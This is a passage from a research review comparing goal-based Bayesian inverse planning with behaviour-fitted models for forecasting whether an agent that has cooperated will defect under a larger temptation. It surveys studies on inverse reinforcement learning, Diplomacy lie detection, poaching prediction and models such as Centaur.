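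The researchers also compared several assumptions about goals. In one version the agent kept a single goal throughout. In another it could change its goal after any step, and in a third it could visit a subgoal on the way. A simpler rule used only the latest move. The version with changing goals matched people's judgements best in the first experiment, with β at 2 and a 25% chance of a change after each step. Allowing for such changes would barely change the partner's forecast, which would stay between 19.6% and 19.9%, because each possible change pulls the probability of an opportunist back towards the prior of 0.2.

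Their third experiment tested predictions of future actions, but the maze and the agent's goal stayed the same. It therefore did not test the move from a familiar situation to a new one, which a forecast for T = 15 requires. Baker and colleagues had earlier applied the approach to changed surroundings in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, but that model accounted for people's inferences only qualitatively.

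A list of goals is too restrictive when an agent cares about many things to different degrees. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead assigns probabilities to reward functions, which give a reward for every state. In the paper's example, an agent keeps returning to a state where its next move takes it at random to one of three others. Any of the three could be the one it values, so the observer should assign some probability to each.

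Their likelihood is the softmax rule, where β represents the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to choose well. They assume that the agent tries to maximise its reward and that its policy does not change over time or in response to earlier events. The prior can include general expectations about rewards. For instance, if the agent seems to be pursuing a few specific goals, the observer can expect most states to have low rewards and a few to have high ones.

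Computing the total in step 4 is impractical because there are so many possible reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir instead use an algorithm called PolicyWalk, which samples reward functions and visits the more probable ones more often. Each step proposes a slightly different reward function and moves to it with a probability that depends on the ratio between the two functions' probabilities, so the total cancels out. The algorithm reduces computation by replanning only when the change in rewards makes the current plan suboptimal. On randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states, this method recovered rewards substantially more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm. The agents in these tests were imperfect because they either had not finished learning or looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

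Ramachandran and Amir also prove that someone who wants to perform the agent's task well can average the reward functions and plan once for the average. To forecast the partner's actions, however, the observer has to plan for each type separately and then average the resulting actions. Averaging the reward functions first would give an inner cost of defecting of 0.803 × 20, or about 16, and a partner with that cost would not defect until T exceeded 26. The forecast probability of defection at T = 15 would then be close to zero, although there is a 19.7% chance that the partner is an opportunist with no inner cost. Keeping only the most probable type would produce the same error.

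### Inferring beliefs as well as goals

An observer can infer what an agent wants from its actions only by considering what the agent believed when it acted. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) gives the example of someone who walks past an open Chinese restaurant to a room from which they can see a Japanese one, then turns back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, the walk suggests that they wanted Japanese food most and Chinese food next. If it was open, the walk suggests no strong preference.

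Bayesian theory of mind handles this by giving a probability to each combination of goal and belief:

P(goal, belief | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal, belief) × P(belief | what the agent has seen) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer still has to divide by the total. The belief term is updated with what the agent observes. For example, once the walker can see the Japanese restaurant, the model replaces their guess about whether it is open with the truth.

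Beliefs can make the partner's record more informative. Suppose half of all opportunists are sure that the observer would notice a defection, and half think they have a two-thirds chance of getting away with it. When T = 3, an opportunist of the second kind values defecting at 3 + 6 = 9, only 1 less than cooperating. It would cooperate in a single round with probability 0.73, but in all twenty with probability only 0.002. The record nearly rules out this kind of opportunist, and the forecast for T = 15 falls to 10.9%. The observer has mainly learned that the partner, if it is an opportunist, expects to be caught.

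People seem to use forecasts of this kind to decide whether another person is worth watching. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), participants in a treasure hunt needed an amulet from one of several wizards, but only a second player knew which wizard had it. At each step, participants could move or take a smaller penalty to watch the second player move. A model of the task inferred the second player's goal, simulated the moves that would follow from each possible goal and weighted them by that goal's posterior probability. It then estimated whether seeing those moves would reveal anything useful. The number of steps the model spent watching had a correlation of 0.83 with the number people spent. In one map, people stopped watching after about four steps, when the second player was clearly heading for a treasure that participants had no use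 for. The study measured how long people watched, so it does not show how accurate their forecasts were.

### Planners that make mistakes

The softmax rule treats mistakes as random slips. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which infers goals from written descriptions of scenes, uses the rule but notes that it covers only unsystematic departures from the best choice. It therefore doesn't cover a person who never looks far ahead and so makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

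*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2020) models the planning process itself. Its simulated agent searches for a plan with limited effort, carries out part of it and then searches again. The agent can walk into a dead end because it has not yet looked that far, then turn back. Under a softmax model, these actions would be a series of improbable mistakes, but a model of limited planning can account for them as a sensible attempt by an agent that had not planned far enough ahead.

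The observer now has to infer the agent's plan as well as its goal. The researchers' algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps guesses about both. When the agent acts, the algorithm extends the guessed plans only as far as necessary and gives more weight to the guesses that fit the action. It can infer goals even when the agent backtracks or fails irreversibly.

Limited planning also affects the forecast for the partner. After twenty identical rounds, an opportunist might keep following its old plan without considering the larger temptation. If there were a 50% chance of this, the forecast for T = 15 would fall from 19.6% to 9.8%. But the observer would have no reason to think the partner more trustworthy, because the partner might reconsider in the next round.

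A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), deals with cases where there are too many possible goals to list. In one task, an agent spells words by stacking lettered blocks. When the agent puts "i" on "n", the algorithm proposes "pink" as a possible goal, then uses inverse planning to check that guess against the agent's next actions. This is an efficient way to find goals that an agent is visibly working towards. It may be less useful for conditional defection, because twenty acts of cooperation give the algorithm little reason to propose that a partner would defect in other circumstances.

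### Working out who is allied with whom

When three or more agents interact, an agent may cooperate with some to compete with others, so the observer also needs to know whom each agent is working with. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extended inverse planning to social goals, such as helping another agent up a hill or getting in its way.

*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes these relationships with "composable team hierarchies", which combine two kinds of planning. In joint planning, the members of a team choose the actions that maximise their total reward, as if one person controlled them all, and each then carries out its own share. In best response, an agent treats the others' behaviour as fixed and chooses what is best for itself.

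Nesting one kind of planning inside the other produces more complicated relationships, such as B and C planning jointly against A. C can also betray a team of three by planning its own best response while A and B follow the joint plan. The hierarchy can include an A who expects this betrayal and prepares for it. The observer gives each hierarchy a prior, calculates the actions it implies and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule and the softmax rule, just as with individual types.

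The researchers tested this with a hunting game on a grid. Each of nine scenes had three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare was worth 1 point to whoever caught it. A stag was worth 20, but at least two hunters had to catch it together and share the points. Thirty-seven people watched the scenes and judged which hunters were cooperating, and the model's judgements correlated with theirs at 0.90. A single move was often enough to reveal an alliance, but the inference could be overturned by one reversal, as when two hunters seemed to be cornering a stag together until one of them went for a hare at the last minute.

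People and the model also predicted the hunters' next moves. The model's predictions correlated with people's at 0.74, compared with 0.38 for a model in which every hunter responds to the others and no one plans jointly. These figures measure agreement with people's predictions, which may be wrong. In one scene, people inferred an alliance sooner than the model did, and giving cooperative hierarchies a higher prior brought the model closer to people's judgments.

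Shum and colleagues note that the calculations become impractical for large groups and that the method does not easily represent punishment or dislike. They leave estimating how likely an agent is to change its alliances to future work. Forecasting betrayal requires that estimate, or at least a model of the rewards that would make changing sides worthwhile.

### Language models within the calculation

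Researchers have begun to use language models to supply the possible goals, the likelihoods of actions and the rules of the environment, while keeping the Bayesian calculation separate.

Gelpí and colleagues use a language model to propose hypotheses and to estimate how likely each action would be if a given hypothesis were true. An ordinary program then applies Bayes' rule. In the version of the restaurant task where the Japanese restaurant was closed, GPT-4o proposed twenty hypotheses about the person's tastes. The combined system gave the correct one a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o alone gave it 1.2% when asked for the probabilities directly and 11.9% when prompted to reason step by step. In a second study with a fixed list of hypotheses, the system's probabilities correlated at 0.94 with those of an exact Bayesian model. Doing the arithmetic outside the language model tended to help smaller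 models most.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* uses a language model to estimate how probable a person's next action would be under each combination of goal and belief. These estimates replace the softmax likelihood. A very large model supplies general knowledge, and a small model trained on household scenes adjusts the large model's estimates.

Both systems were tested on MMToM-QA, a benchmark about people looking for objects in an apartment. On questions about goals, with only written descriptions as input, GPT-4 alone answered 34.0% correctly, Gelpí and colleagues' system 67.5%, the action-scoring system 72.9% and people 74.0%. When video was added and the questions covered beliefs as well as goals, the action-scoring system reached 81.3%, 4.6 percentage points above the best earlier method but well below the human score of 93.0%. It scored about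 80% in five settings outside its training, including outer space and a medieval castle.

A language model can also write the planning problem. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes LIRAS, a system in which a language model turns instructions and pictures into a formal description of the environment and the agent. A separate program then infers the agent's goals, beliefs, rewards or costs. On two tasks from earlier psychology experiments, LIRAS's correlations with people's judgements ranged from 0.75 to 0.87, while those of OpenAI's o3 without this structure ranged from 0.33 to 0.80. When the language model also did the inference from the formal description, the correlations fell to between −0.08 and 0.20.

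LIRAS's advantage over o3 was less consistent on a set of puzzles with keys and doors. It did clearly better when one key could open several doors, but o3 was slightly ahead in two of the other variants. The comparisons in all three papers use models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help with the inference. The researchers say that LIRAS cannot yet adequately capture interactions among several agents, particularly competitive ones, which limits its use for opponent modelling.

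Small errors in a language model's scores can add up over a long record. Suppose it put the chance of cooperation at T = 3 at 0.95 for an opportunist and 0.99 for a committed partner. Twenty rounds of cooperation at T = 3 would then lower the probability of an opportunist from 0.2 to 0.099. The observer would seem to have learned a good deal about the partner, but the change would come entirely from two rough guesses. Calculating the values from the payoffs is safer when the payoffs are known. Gelpí and colleagues add that language models may propose biased or stereotyped hypotheses, which the Bayesian calculation can then entrench.

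### Whether agents act on their goals and beliefs

Every method in this section assumes that an agent has fairly stable goals and beliefs and that its actions follow from them. Two studies from 2026 test this assumption in language-model agents, which are language models that choose actions in an environment. Both ask gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, to navigate simple grids.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, trained classifiers to reconstruct the agent's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% would have been correct on that map. This suggests many apparent failures to pursue the goal were mistakes about the surroundings. But the reconstructed maps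 were rough, and the agent's moves fitted the real grid slightly better overall.

The agent also pursued keys that it didn't need and hadn't been asked to collect. When the researchers removed a locked door but left its key in the grid, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. In another test, where two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. An observer that considered only the assigned goal would have mispredicted these moves, which were too systematic to attribute to choice noise.

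In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether inferred values could predict a language model agent's choices. They used inverse reinforcement learning with a softmax rule to estimate how much the agent valued each position, then predicted moves they had held back. The predictions were right 29.2% of the time when the agent had to answer without reasoning first, and 45.2% of the time when it had reasoned. Guessing among the four moves would give 25%. The same method recovered much more structure from the moves of an optimal planner, so the method alone probably does not explain the weak predictions.

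Reasoning also made the agent's actions more consistent with its apparent beliefs. Okcu and colleagues measured how much value the agent lost by not taking the best action, given its decoded beliefs and inferred values. The average loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after reasoning. Even then, the agent did not always act on what it knew. In three cases the researchers describe, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose it anyway.

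Both studies concern one small model in a simple environment, and stronger agents may be more consistent. If reasoning has the same effect elsewhere, a single value of β will not fit all of an agent's decisions. An observer might assume more noise for routine choices and less for deliberate ones. For example, a partner may give little thought to the twentieth round at T = 3 but is likely to think carefully about an offer of 15.

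## How goal-based forecasts compare with behaviour-fitted ones

After twenty rounds of cooperation at T = 3, the goal-based model forecasts a 19.6% chance of defection at T = 15, while the rule of succession forecasts 4.5%. Both forecasts allow for either outcome, so an observer would need many partners with the same record, not just one, to tell which is better. On the usual squared-error score, the forecast closer to the true rate of defection scores better, so the goal-based one would do better if more than about 12% of those partners defected.

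Researchers have compared the two kinds of model in other settings, including board games and wildlife crime. The results depend heavily on how much the new situation differs from the ones used to fit the models.

### Detecting lies in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who captures 18 of them wins. Before each turn, the players exchange private messages and then reveal their orders all at once, so a player can promise support and attack instead.

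Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built a lie detector for the game, called CTRL-D. It first turns a message into a proposal with two parts: a request for the recipient to make certain moves, and a promise about the sender's own moves. It then estimates what would follow, using part of CICERO, an AI system from Meta that plays Diplomacy at a human level. CICERO's value function estimates a player's future reward from the moves that everyone makes. CTRL-D uses it to calculate three signs of deception:

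| Sign | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | u<sub>R</sub>(request, promise) − u<sub>R</sub>(plan, promise) | What the recipient gains by agreeing, if the sender keeps the promise |
| Switch | u<sub>R</sub>(request, promise) − u<sub>R</sub>(request, betrayal) | What the recipient loses if it agrees and the sender breaks the promise |
| Edge | u<sub>S</sub>(request, betrayal) − u<sub>S</sub>(plan, betrayal) | What the sender gains if the recipient agrees, given that the sender breaks the promise |

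Here u<sub>R</sub> is the value to the recipient and u<sub>S</sub> is the value to the sender. The recipient's moves come first in the brackets and the sender's second. "Plan" means the moves the recipient would have made without the proposal. CTRL-D takes these moves from CICERO's own strategy.

Suppose Austria asks Italy for support and promises support in return. In this invented example, Italy expects 8 if both do as proposed, 5 if it follows its own plan while Austria keeps the promise, and 2 if it agrees and Austria betrays it. The bait is 3 (8 minus 5) and the switch is 6 (8 minus 2). Betrayal is worth 9 to Austria if Italy has agreed and 6 if it has not, so the edge is 3. The offer is attractive to Italy, but Italy would lose a lot if it trusted Austria and was betrayed.

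In the running example, an opportunist compares 15 from defecting with 10 from cooperating. None of the three signs exactly matches this comparison. Edge compares two outcomes in which the sender breaks its word, so it measures what the sender gains from the recipient's trust but not what the sender would have earned by being honest.

CTRL-D feeds these three numbers and a numerical summary of the message's text into a small neural network. The researchers trained the network on games whose players had marked their own lies, then tested it on 1,000 other messages, 80 of which were lies. CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. Its precision was therefore 0.950 (19 of the 20 flagged messages), and its recall was 0.238 (19 of the 80 lies).

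For comparison, the researchers asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B to judge directly whether each message was deceptive. Its recall was higher, at 0.551, but its precision was only 0.095. Since 8% of the messages were lies, flagging messages at random would have given a precision of about 0.08. A stricter version, which flagged a message when the promised moves differed from those CICERO expected, had a precision of 0.147 and a recall of 0.065.

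It is hard to tell how much the values contributed to CTRL-D's precision, because Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report results for the text alone or the values alone. The language model's results do not show what text alone can do either. The model was small, worked from instructions, whereas the classifier was trained on labelled lies, and was given the moves that CICERO expected from the sender. A fairer comparison is with an older neural network that other researchers had trained on the same kind of labelled messages. The paper's results table lists its precision as 0.263 and its recall as 0.171, although the body of the paper gives the precision as 0.104.

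One result does suggest the values matter. Of the 61 lies CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no explicit proposal to evaluate. The researchers checked the other 20 and corrected the proposals CTRL-D had extracted wrongly. CTRL-D then caught five more lies, which raised its recall to 0.300. The wording of those messages had not changed, so the extra detections presumably came from the values.

The researchers also ran CTRL-D on a much larger collection of games played by both people and CICERO. Nobody had labelled the lies in these games, so reviewers compared the sender's promises with the orders the sender then gave. This comparison is closer to forecasting defection than judging whether the sender meant to lie. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of messages with a precision of 0.727, compared with 0.282 for the stricter version of the language model. The reviewers checked only flagged messages, so recall is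 unknown.

CTRL-D assumed that every player wanted to win, so it did not have to infer their goals. In the running example, this would be like knowing that every partner is an opportunist. The assumption leaves out players who keep their word despite an incentive to defect. In CTRL-D's one false alarm in the first test, Germany could have made a short-term gain by betraying Russia but did not. A committed partner at T = 15 would behave the same way.

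### The same movements in a different maze

In *Theory-based Social Goal Inference* (2008), Baker, Goodman and Tenenbaum had twenty people watch two dots move around a maze and judge whether each dot was approaching the other, avoiding it, or impossible to classify. The dots moved in four ways, such as towards each other or both in the same direction, in seven contexts. Three of the contexts had identical paths and differed only in the gaps in a wall.

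The researchers compared two explanations of people's judgements, inverse planning and a model based on motion cues. In the cue model, a dot that gets closer to another is probably approaching it, and one that moves away is probably avoiding it. This model made the same prediction in all three contexts, but people's judgements changed with the position of the gap, and the planning model predicted those changes closely.

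In one scene, a red dot headed towards a green one although there was an exit behind it. People were fairly sure the red dot was trying to approach the green one, since a dot trying to escape would have used the exit. When the researchers closed the exit, people became uncertain, because heading towards the green dot might now have been the best way to escape.

The experiment shows that people interpret movements in light of the alternatives, and that a rule based on movement alone cannot reproduce this. It does not show that inverse planning forecasts behaviour better, since the task was to match people's judgements and the dots had no later actions to predict. The comparison model was also weak, because Baker and colleagues wrote it by hand and it could not plan around walls. A network trained on many mazes could have learned that an exit's position matters.

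### Predicting choices between unfamiliar lotteries

Economists face a similar problem when they use people's past choices to predict their choices on new terms. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) collected 44 datasets, each from a different group of people. Participants saw lotteries with two possible prizes and stated the certainty equivalent of each, which is the guaranteed amount they considered as good as the lottery.

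Two of the models assume that people's preferences have a particular form. Expected utility theory, in the version used, has a single parameter for how much people dislike risk. Cumulative prospect theory has four parameters, so it can represent people who treat losses differently from gains and give some probabilities too much or too little weight. The other two models, a random forest and a kernel regression, are general machine-learning methods that fit the answers without assuming any theory of preferences.

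When the researchers fitted and tested the models on the same group, both machine-learning methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% larger.

The models' ranking changed when the researchers fitted each model to one group and used it to predict another. They divided each model's error by the lowest error of any model fitted directly to the new group. In the middle 90% of cases, this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

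The machine-learning methods could predict the choices of new people as long as the lotteries were familiar. Thirty of the groups came from a study that used almost the same 27 lotteries in 30 countries, and among those groups the random forest predicted about as well as prospect theory. This suggests that the flexible methods' weaker predictions elsewhere were not due to learning the peculiarities of one group of people.

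Andrews and colleagues explain the difference with an example. Someone values a lottery with an even chance of paying 10 or nothing at 3. An expected utility model can fit this answer exactly, and so can a decision tree that predicts 3 for every lottery. A new lottery pays 20 with a 10% chance and 10 otherwise. The expected utility model predicts about 10.8, close to the true answer of 11 in the example. The tree still predicts 3, although the lottery cannot pay less than 10.

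Twenty rounds at T = 3 resemble the hardest cases in this study, the three groups in which every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. According to a simple rule the researchers fitted to their results, the random forest's error was 5.47 times prospect theory's when one of these groups supplied the training data, and 1.43 times otherwise. The gap narrowed when the models learned from three groups instead of one, presumably because three groups cover more kinds of lottery.

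These results concern choices between lotteries, with no other player to cooperate with or betray. They also depend on the economic models being roughly right about how people value money. In the running example, the equivalent assumption is that partners compare T with the value of the relationship. Even so, this is the clearest evidence that a model of preferences helps when payoffs fall outside the range of the data. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a review, connects it with a 2019 finding that economic models gave better advice than black-box methods on cash-transfer programmes in new places. The review adds that more studies are needed to establish how widely the result holds.

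Behavioural cloning has a similar weakness. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers a policy that copies an agent wherever data exist and chooses at random everywhere else. In a new environment, this policy can behave nonsensically. When the observer kept a separate count for T = 15, the 50% forecast likewise amounted to choosing at random between two actions.

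### Drivers who make room

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, compared the two approaches in simulated traffic. A robot car drove ahead of a human-driven car on a three-lane road, with trucks blocking the middle and right lanes further on. The robot could wait for the human to pass and then move left, or merge in front and rely on the human to slow down. Merging in front brought a higher reward, but the robot would try it only if it expected the human to make room.

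The goal-based model represented the driver as wanting to make progress, stay in lane and avoid collisions, and the weights on these goals were fitted to data. The behaviour-fitted model was a neural network that predicted the driver's movements directly. Both were trained first on data from the human driving alone, then on examples of the human driving near a robot that kept a constant speed and only mildly influenced the human.

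With the goal-based model, the robot merged in front before it had any interaction data, because the model already predicted that the driver would avoid a crash. With the neural network, the robot waited, and more examples of mild influence did not help. Training the network on the robot's own driving did not help much either, because the robot never attempted the merge and so never collected evidence that the driver would give way. The network caught up only when trained on data from a robot that was already driving well, and even then it needed about ten times as much data as the goal-based model.

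In this first test, the simulated driver matched the goal-based model's assumptions exactly, which no real driver would. The researchers then varied the driver. Some versions had blind spots or looked only one step ahead, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the robot. The goal-based robot still earned at least as much reward as the other robot, but partly by luck. It wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so it merged in front. Merging was the better move in the long run, but with a correct prediction, the robot's short planning horizon would have kept it from finding that move.

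The study therefore measured whether predictions led to good driving, not whether they were accurate. Swamy and colleagues expect that the neural network would usually overtake the goal-based model with enough of the right data. They also describe an earlier version of the task in which nearly any prediction, right or wrong, led to the correct plan. Similarly, if the loss from a defection is large enough, an observer deciding whether to send a deposit might refuse whether the forecast is 4.5% or 19.6%.

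The neural networks in this study are old and small by current standards. Newer learned models are more adaptable, but their tests involve new opponents rather than new payoffs. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) combines four networks. Three learn to predict an opponent's actions, its observations and the future state of the game, and the fourth learns to predict the modeller's own future rewards. A further component learns how much weight to give each network in a particular game. Across foraging, pursuit, poker and football, the combination matched or beat earlier methods. The paper also examines how such models handle opponents they did not meet in training, but those opponents follow fixed policies under the usual rules of the game. A model could do well against them without being able to predict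 what a familiar opponent would do if the prizes were five times as large.

### Forecasting where poachers will strike

Behaviour-fitted models performed best in a comparison on real crimes. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* (2017), Kar, Ford and colleagues divided Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda into 2,522 one-kilometre squares and used thirteen years of ranger records to predict which squares poachers would attack.

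The best earlier model, CAPTURE, came from work in behavioural game theory and applies the softmax rule to a score for each square, based on features such as animal density, distance to water and the amount of patrolling. It also estimates how likely rangers are to notice an attack. The new system, INTERCEPT, takes a majority vote among five decision trees, which are sets of yes-or-no questions about a square.

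The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are. On the 2014 data, INTERCEPT scored 0.41 and CAPTURE 0.31. In 2015, after rangers began collecting data differently, INTERCEPT scored 0.49 and CAPTURE 0.21. INTERCEPT's precision that year was 0.63, compared with 0.13 for CAPTURE, which predicted far too many attacks.

Rangers then spent a month patrolling two areas that were selected using INTERCEPT and that they had seldom visited. They found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and a store of ten antelope snares, and recorded signs of illegal activity at about ten times the average historical rate. The patrols showed that the forecasts could be useful in practice, but did not compare these areas with areas chosen by another method.

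This is a setback for models of the poacher's choice, but it is weaker evidence against modelling goals, because CAPTURE contains no explicit account of what an animal is worth to a poacher or how bad getting caught would be. Like the decision trees, it learns from past attacks which features go with an attack, but it combines them using a fixed formula. Kar and colleagues also attribute some of its errors to the fitting procedure, which favoured predicting what rangers would observe. The model could do this well while badly overestimating how many squares poachers would attack.

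Other behaviour-fitted models also did poorly. In 2014, a weighted decision tree, a support vector machine and a boosted set of trees scored between 0.11 and 0.13, well below CAPTURE. But CAPTURE used patrols from the period it was predicting, which poachers may not know about in advance. A version that used the previous period's patrols, as a real forecast would have to, scored 0.13. So the result favours one carefully built set of trees over everything else the researchers tried.

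The poachers' incentives also stayed much the same. The park, the animals and the roads were the same as in the training years, and 2015 differed in how rangers collected the data. The study did not include a sudden rise in the price of ivory, which would be closer to a rise in T from 3 to 15.

### Learning from many people and many experiments

The strongest case for behaviour-fitted models is that wide enough data can cover situations that are new for a particular partner. If a model is fitted to thousands of people's responses to many different temptations, its data may include T = 15 even if this partner has never faced it.

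An early example is *Predicting Human Cooperation* (2016), which forecast how often people cooperate in prisoner's dilemma experiments from the structure of the game alone. The forecasts, tested on data not used for training, matched earlier findings that people cooperate more when the game is likely to continue and when the payoffs favour cooperation. People also tend to repeat their previous choice, so much of the accuracy depended on predicting the first round correctly. This inertia helps a model predict the next ordinary round, but an observer watching for defection under a large temptation wants to predict the round where the inertia ends. The test data also may not have included payoffs more extreme than those in the training data.

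Centaur applies the idea on a much larger scale. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), by Marcel Binz and colleagues, describes how they built it by further training a large language model on the results of 160 psychology experiments, which cover more than 60,000 people and 10 million choices. According to Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, the researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%, whose choices it predicted accurately.

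The researchers also tested Centaur on tasks that differed from its training data. In one training experiment, people travelled by spaceship to look for treasure, and the test version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood, where lower is better, was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for a cognitive model designed for the task and 0.63 for the original language model. This means the three models gave the choices people actually made a typical probability of about 60%, 54% and 53%.

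The magic carpets changed the task's story but not the underlying problem, though beating a specialised model on the new version is still impressive. A comparable test for the partner would replace the supplier with a babysitter and leave T at 3.

Much criticism of Centaur concerns whether it explains human thinking. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's choices shows that the model works as people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's (University of Bristol, *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*).

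These objections matter less to someone who only wants a forecast, since a model can predict choices without explaining them. Liu and Ding (2025) raise a more relevant objection in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, where they argue that Centaur is fundamentally limited in how it understands instructions. An observer would have to tell such a model about the new temptation in words. If the model relied more on patterns in earlier choices than on that description, it could still predict cooperation after twenty cooperative choices, despite being told that T is now 15.

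### Programs for routine behaviour

Jha and colleagues give a different reason for leaving goals out of ROTE, the method that explains behaviour with short computer programs. They argue that much of what people do is routine, and that working out people's beliefs and desires may be wasted effort. They compared ROTE with behavioural cloning, with a language model that predicted actions directly, and with AutoToM, which combines inverse planning with goals and beliefs suggested by a language model.

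In a grid world where agents moved around obstacles and carried coloured blocks, ROTE predicted the next action better than the other three methods. This held both for agents that followed ten hand-written programs and for ten people asked to act out the same routines. ROTE predicted the people's next moves about as well as other people did. It was also the most accurate method in a simulated household, where language-model agents did chores and could see only part of their surroundings.

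In a further test, ROTE observed an agent for twenty steps and then predicted the agent's next ten actions on a different map, without revising its programs. Its accuracy fell, but it still did better than the alternatives, including inverse planning. A program such as "patrol anticlockwise" works on any map, whereas a network trained on one map may have learned where the agent turned on that map. The programs also run quickly once written, so long forecasts take much less computation than they do with a method that has to repeat its reasoning at each step.

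This shows that a behaviour-fitted model can generalise if it has found the right rule. The tests favoured models that look for rules, however, because most of the agents in the grid world followed one. People were still much better than ROTE at predicting some tasks, including a clockwise patrol and the goal-directed task of moving all the pink blocks to a corner. In the household, forcing ROTE to describe each agent as a fixed set of states and transitions made its predictions significantly worse. The researchers suggest that traditional inverse planning may suit such settings better. ROTE and AutoToM both used fairly small language models, so stronger ones might improve either approach.

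ROTE's transfer test changed the map but kept the agent's routine the same. Conditional defection is the opposite case, since a larger payoff can make the partner abandon its routine even when its surroundings look the same. A program learned from the twenty rounds would still predict that routine at T = 15, which would be wrong if the partner were an opportunist.

### When each kind of model does better

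Behaviour-fitted models do better when there is plenty of data on similar agents in similar situations. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) makes roughly the same point about imitation, and adds that stronger assumptions become necessary when data are scarce or new cases differ from the old ones. Behaviour-fitted models also have an advantage when agents act from habit, or when nobody can plausibly describe what they want. The poaching forecasts, for example, had many years of records but no good model of the poachers' payoffs.

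Goal-based models do better when the payoffs move outside the range of the data, provided that the modeller knows those payoffs and roughly how agents respond to them. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) names dependence on hand-written models as the main weakness of inverse planning, because performance can suffer when real behaviour breaks the models' assumptions. The results from simulated drivers suggest that some wrong assumptions do little harm, but the designer usually cannot tell in advance which ones.

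A change in the agent's goals is a different problem from a change in its incentives. *HiVAE* (2026) describes a test in which simulated agents start to prefer different destinations. The paper predicts that models that have learned an agent's old preferences will do worse, and that Bayesian theory of mind will be unaffected because it uses only the current journey. That advantage would not help with the partner, because the observer needs a forecast before the round at T = 15 begins, when there is no new behaviour to learn from.

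An observer can also combine the two approaches by using records of other partners to set the goal-based model's prior. If the records cover the temptation in question, the observer can check the goal-based forecast against them, and should probably trust the records where the two disagree.

None of these studies tests the most important forecast here, which is whether an agent that has cooperated at every temptation so far will defect at a larger one than any observed. The lottery study includes payoffs outside the training data but no partner to betray. The driving study goes from mild to strong influence, but its drivers are simulated. In Diplomacy the betrayals are real and the gains from them vary from turn to turn, but the researchers did not train CTRL-D on small temptations and test it on large ones. The case for the 19.6% forecast over the 4.5% one is therefore indirect. It depends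 mainly on the finding that models of preferences predict better when payoffs are unfamiliar, and on the assumption that this holds for relationships as well as lotteries.

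## Checking whether good behaviour can tell the goals apart

After twenty rounds of cooperation at T = 3, the probability that the partner is an opportunist has fallen only from 0.200 to 0.197. An observer could have predicted such a small change before the first round by working out what each type would do at T = 3.

### Why a longer record may not help

Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of odds:

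posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed actions under one type divided by their probability under the other. The ratio for the whole record is the product of the ratios for each round. If two types act alike in every observed situation, each round's ratio is 1, so the product is also 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds, however many rounds are observed.

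The prior odds that the partner is an opportunist are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. If neither type made mistakes, both would always cooperate at T = 3, and the odds would stay at 0.25. The odds fall slightly only because of choice noise. With β = 1, an opportunist would defect by mistake about once in 1,100 rounds and a committed partner almost never, so each act of cooperation multiplies the odds by 0.99909. Halving the odds takes about 760 rounds of cooperation with β = 1 and more than 800,000 with β = 2.

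Even this slow learning depends on the softmax rule, which makes mistakes rarer the worse they are for the agent. If both types slipped once in 1,000 rounds, however bad the slip was for them, the ratio would be exactly 1 again. An observer who halved the odds after watching 760 rounds without a mistake would therefore be relying on an assumption about how often each type slips, without having seen the partner slip at all.

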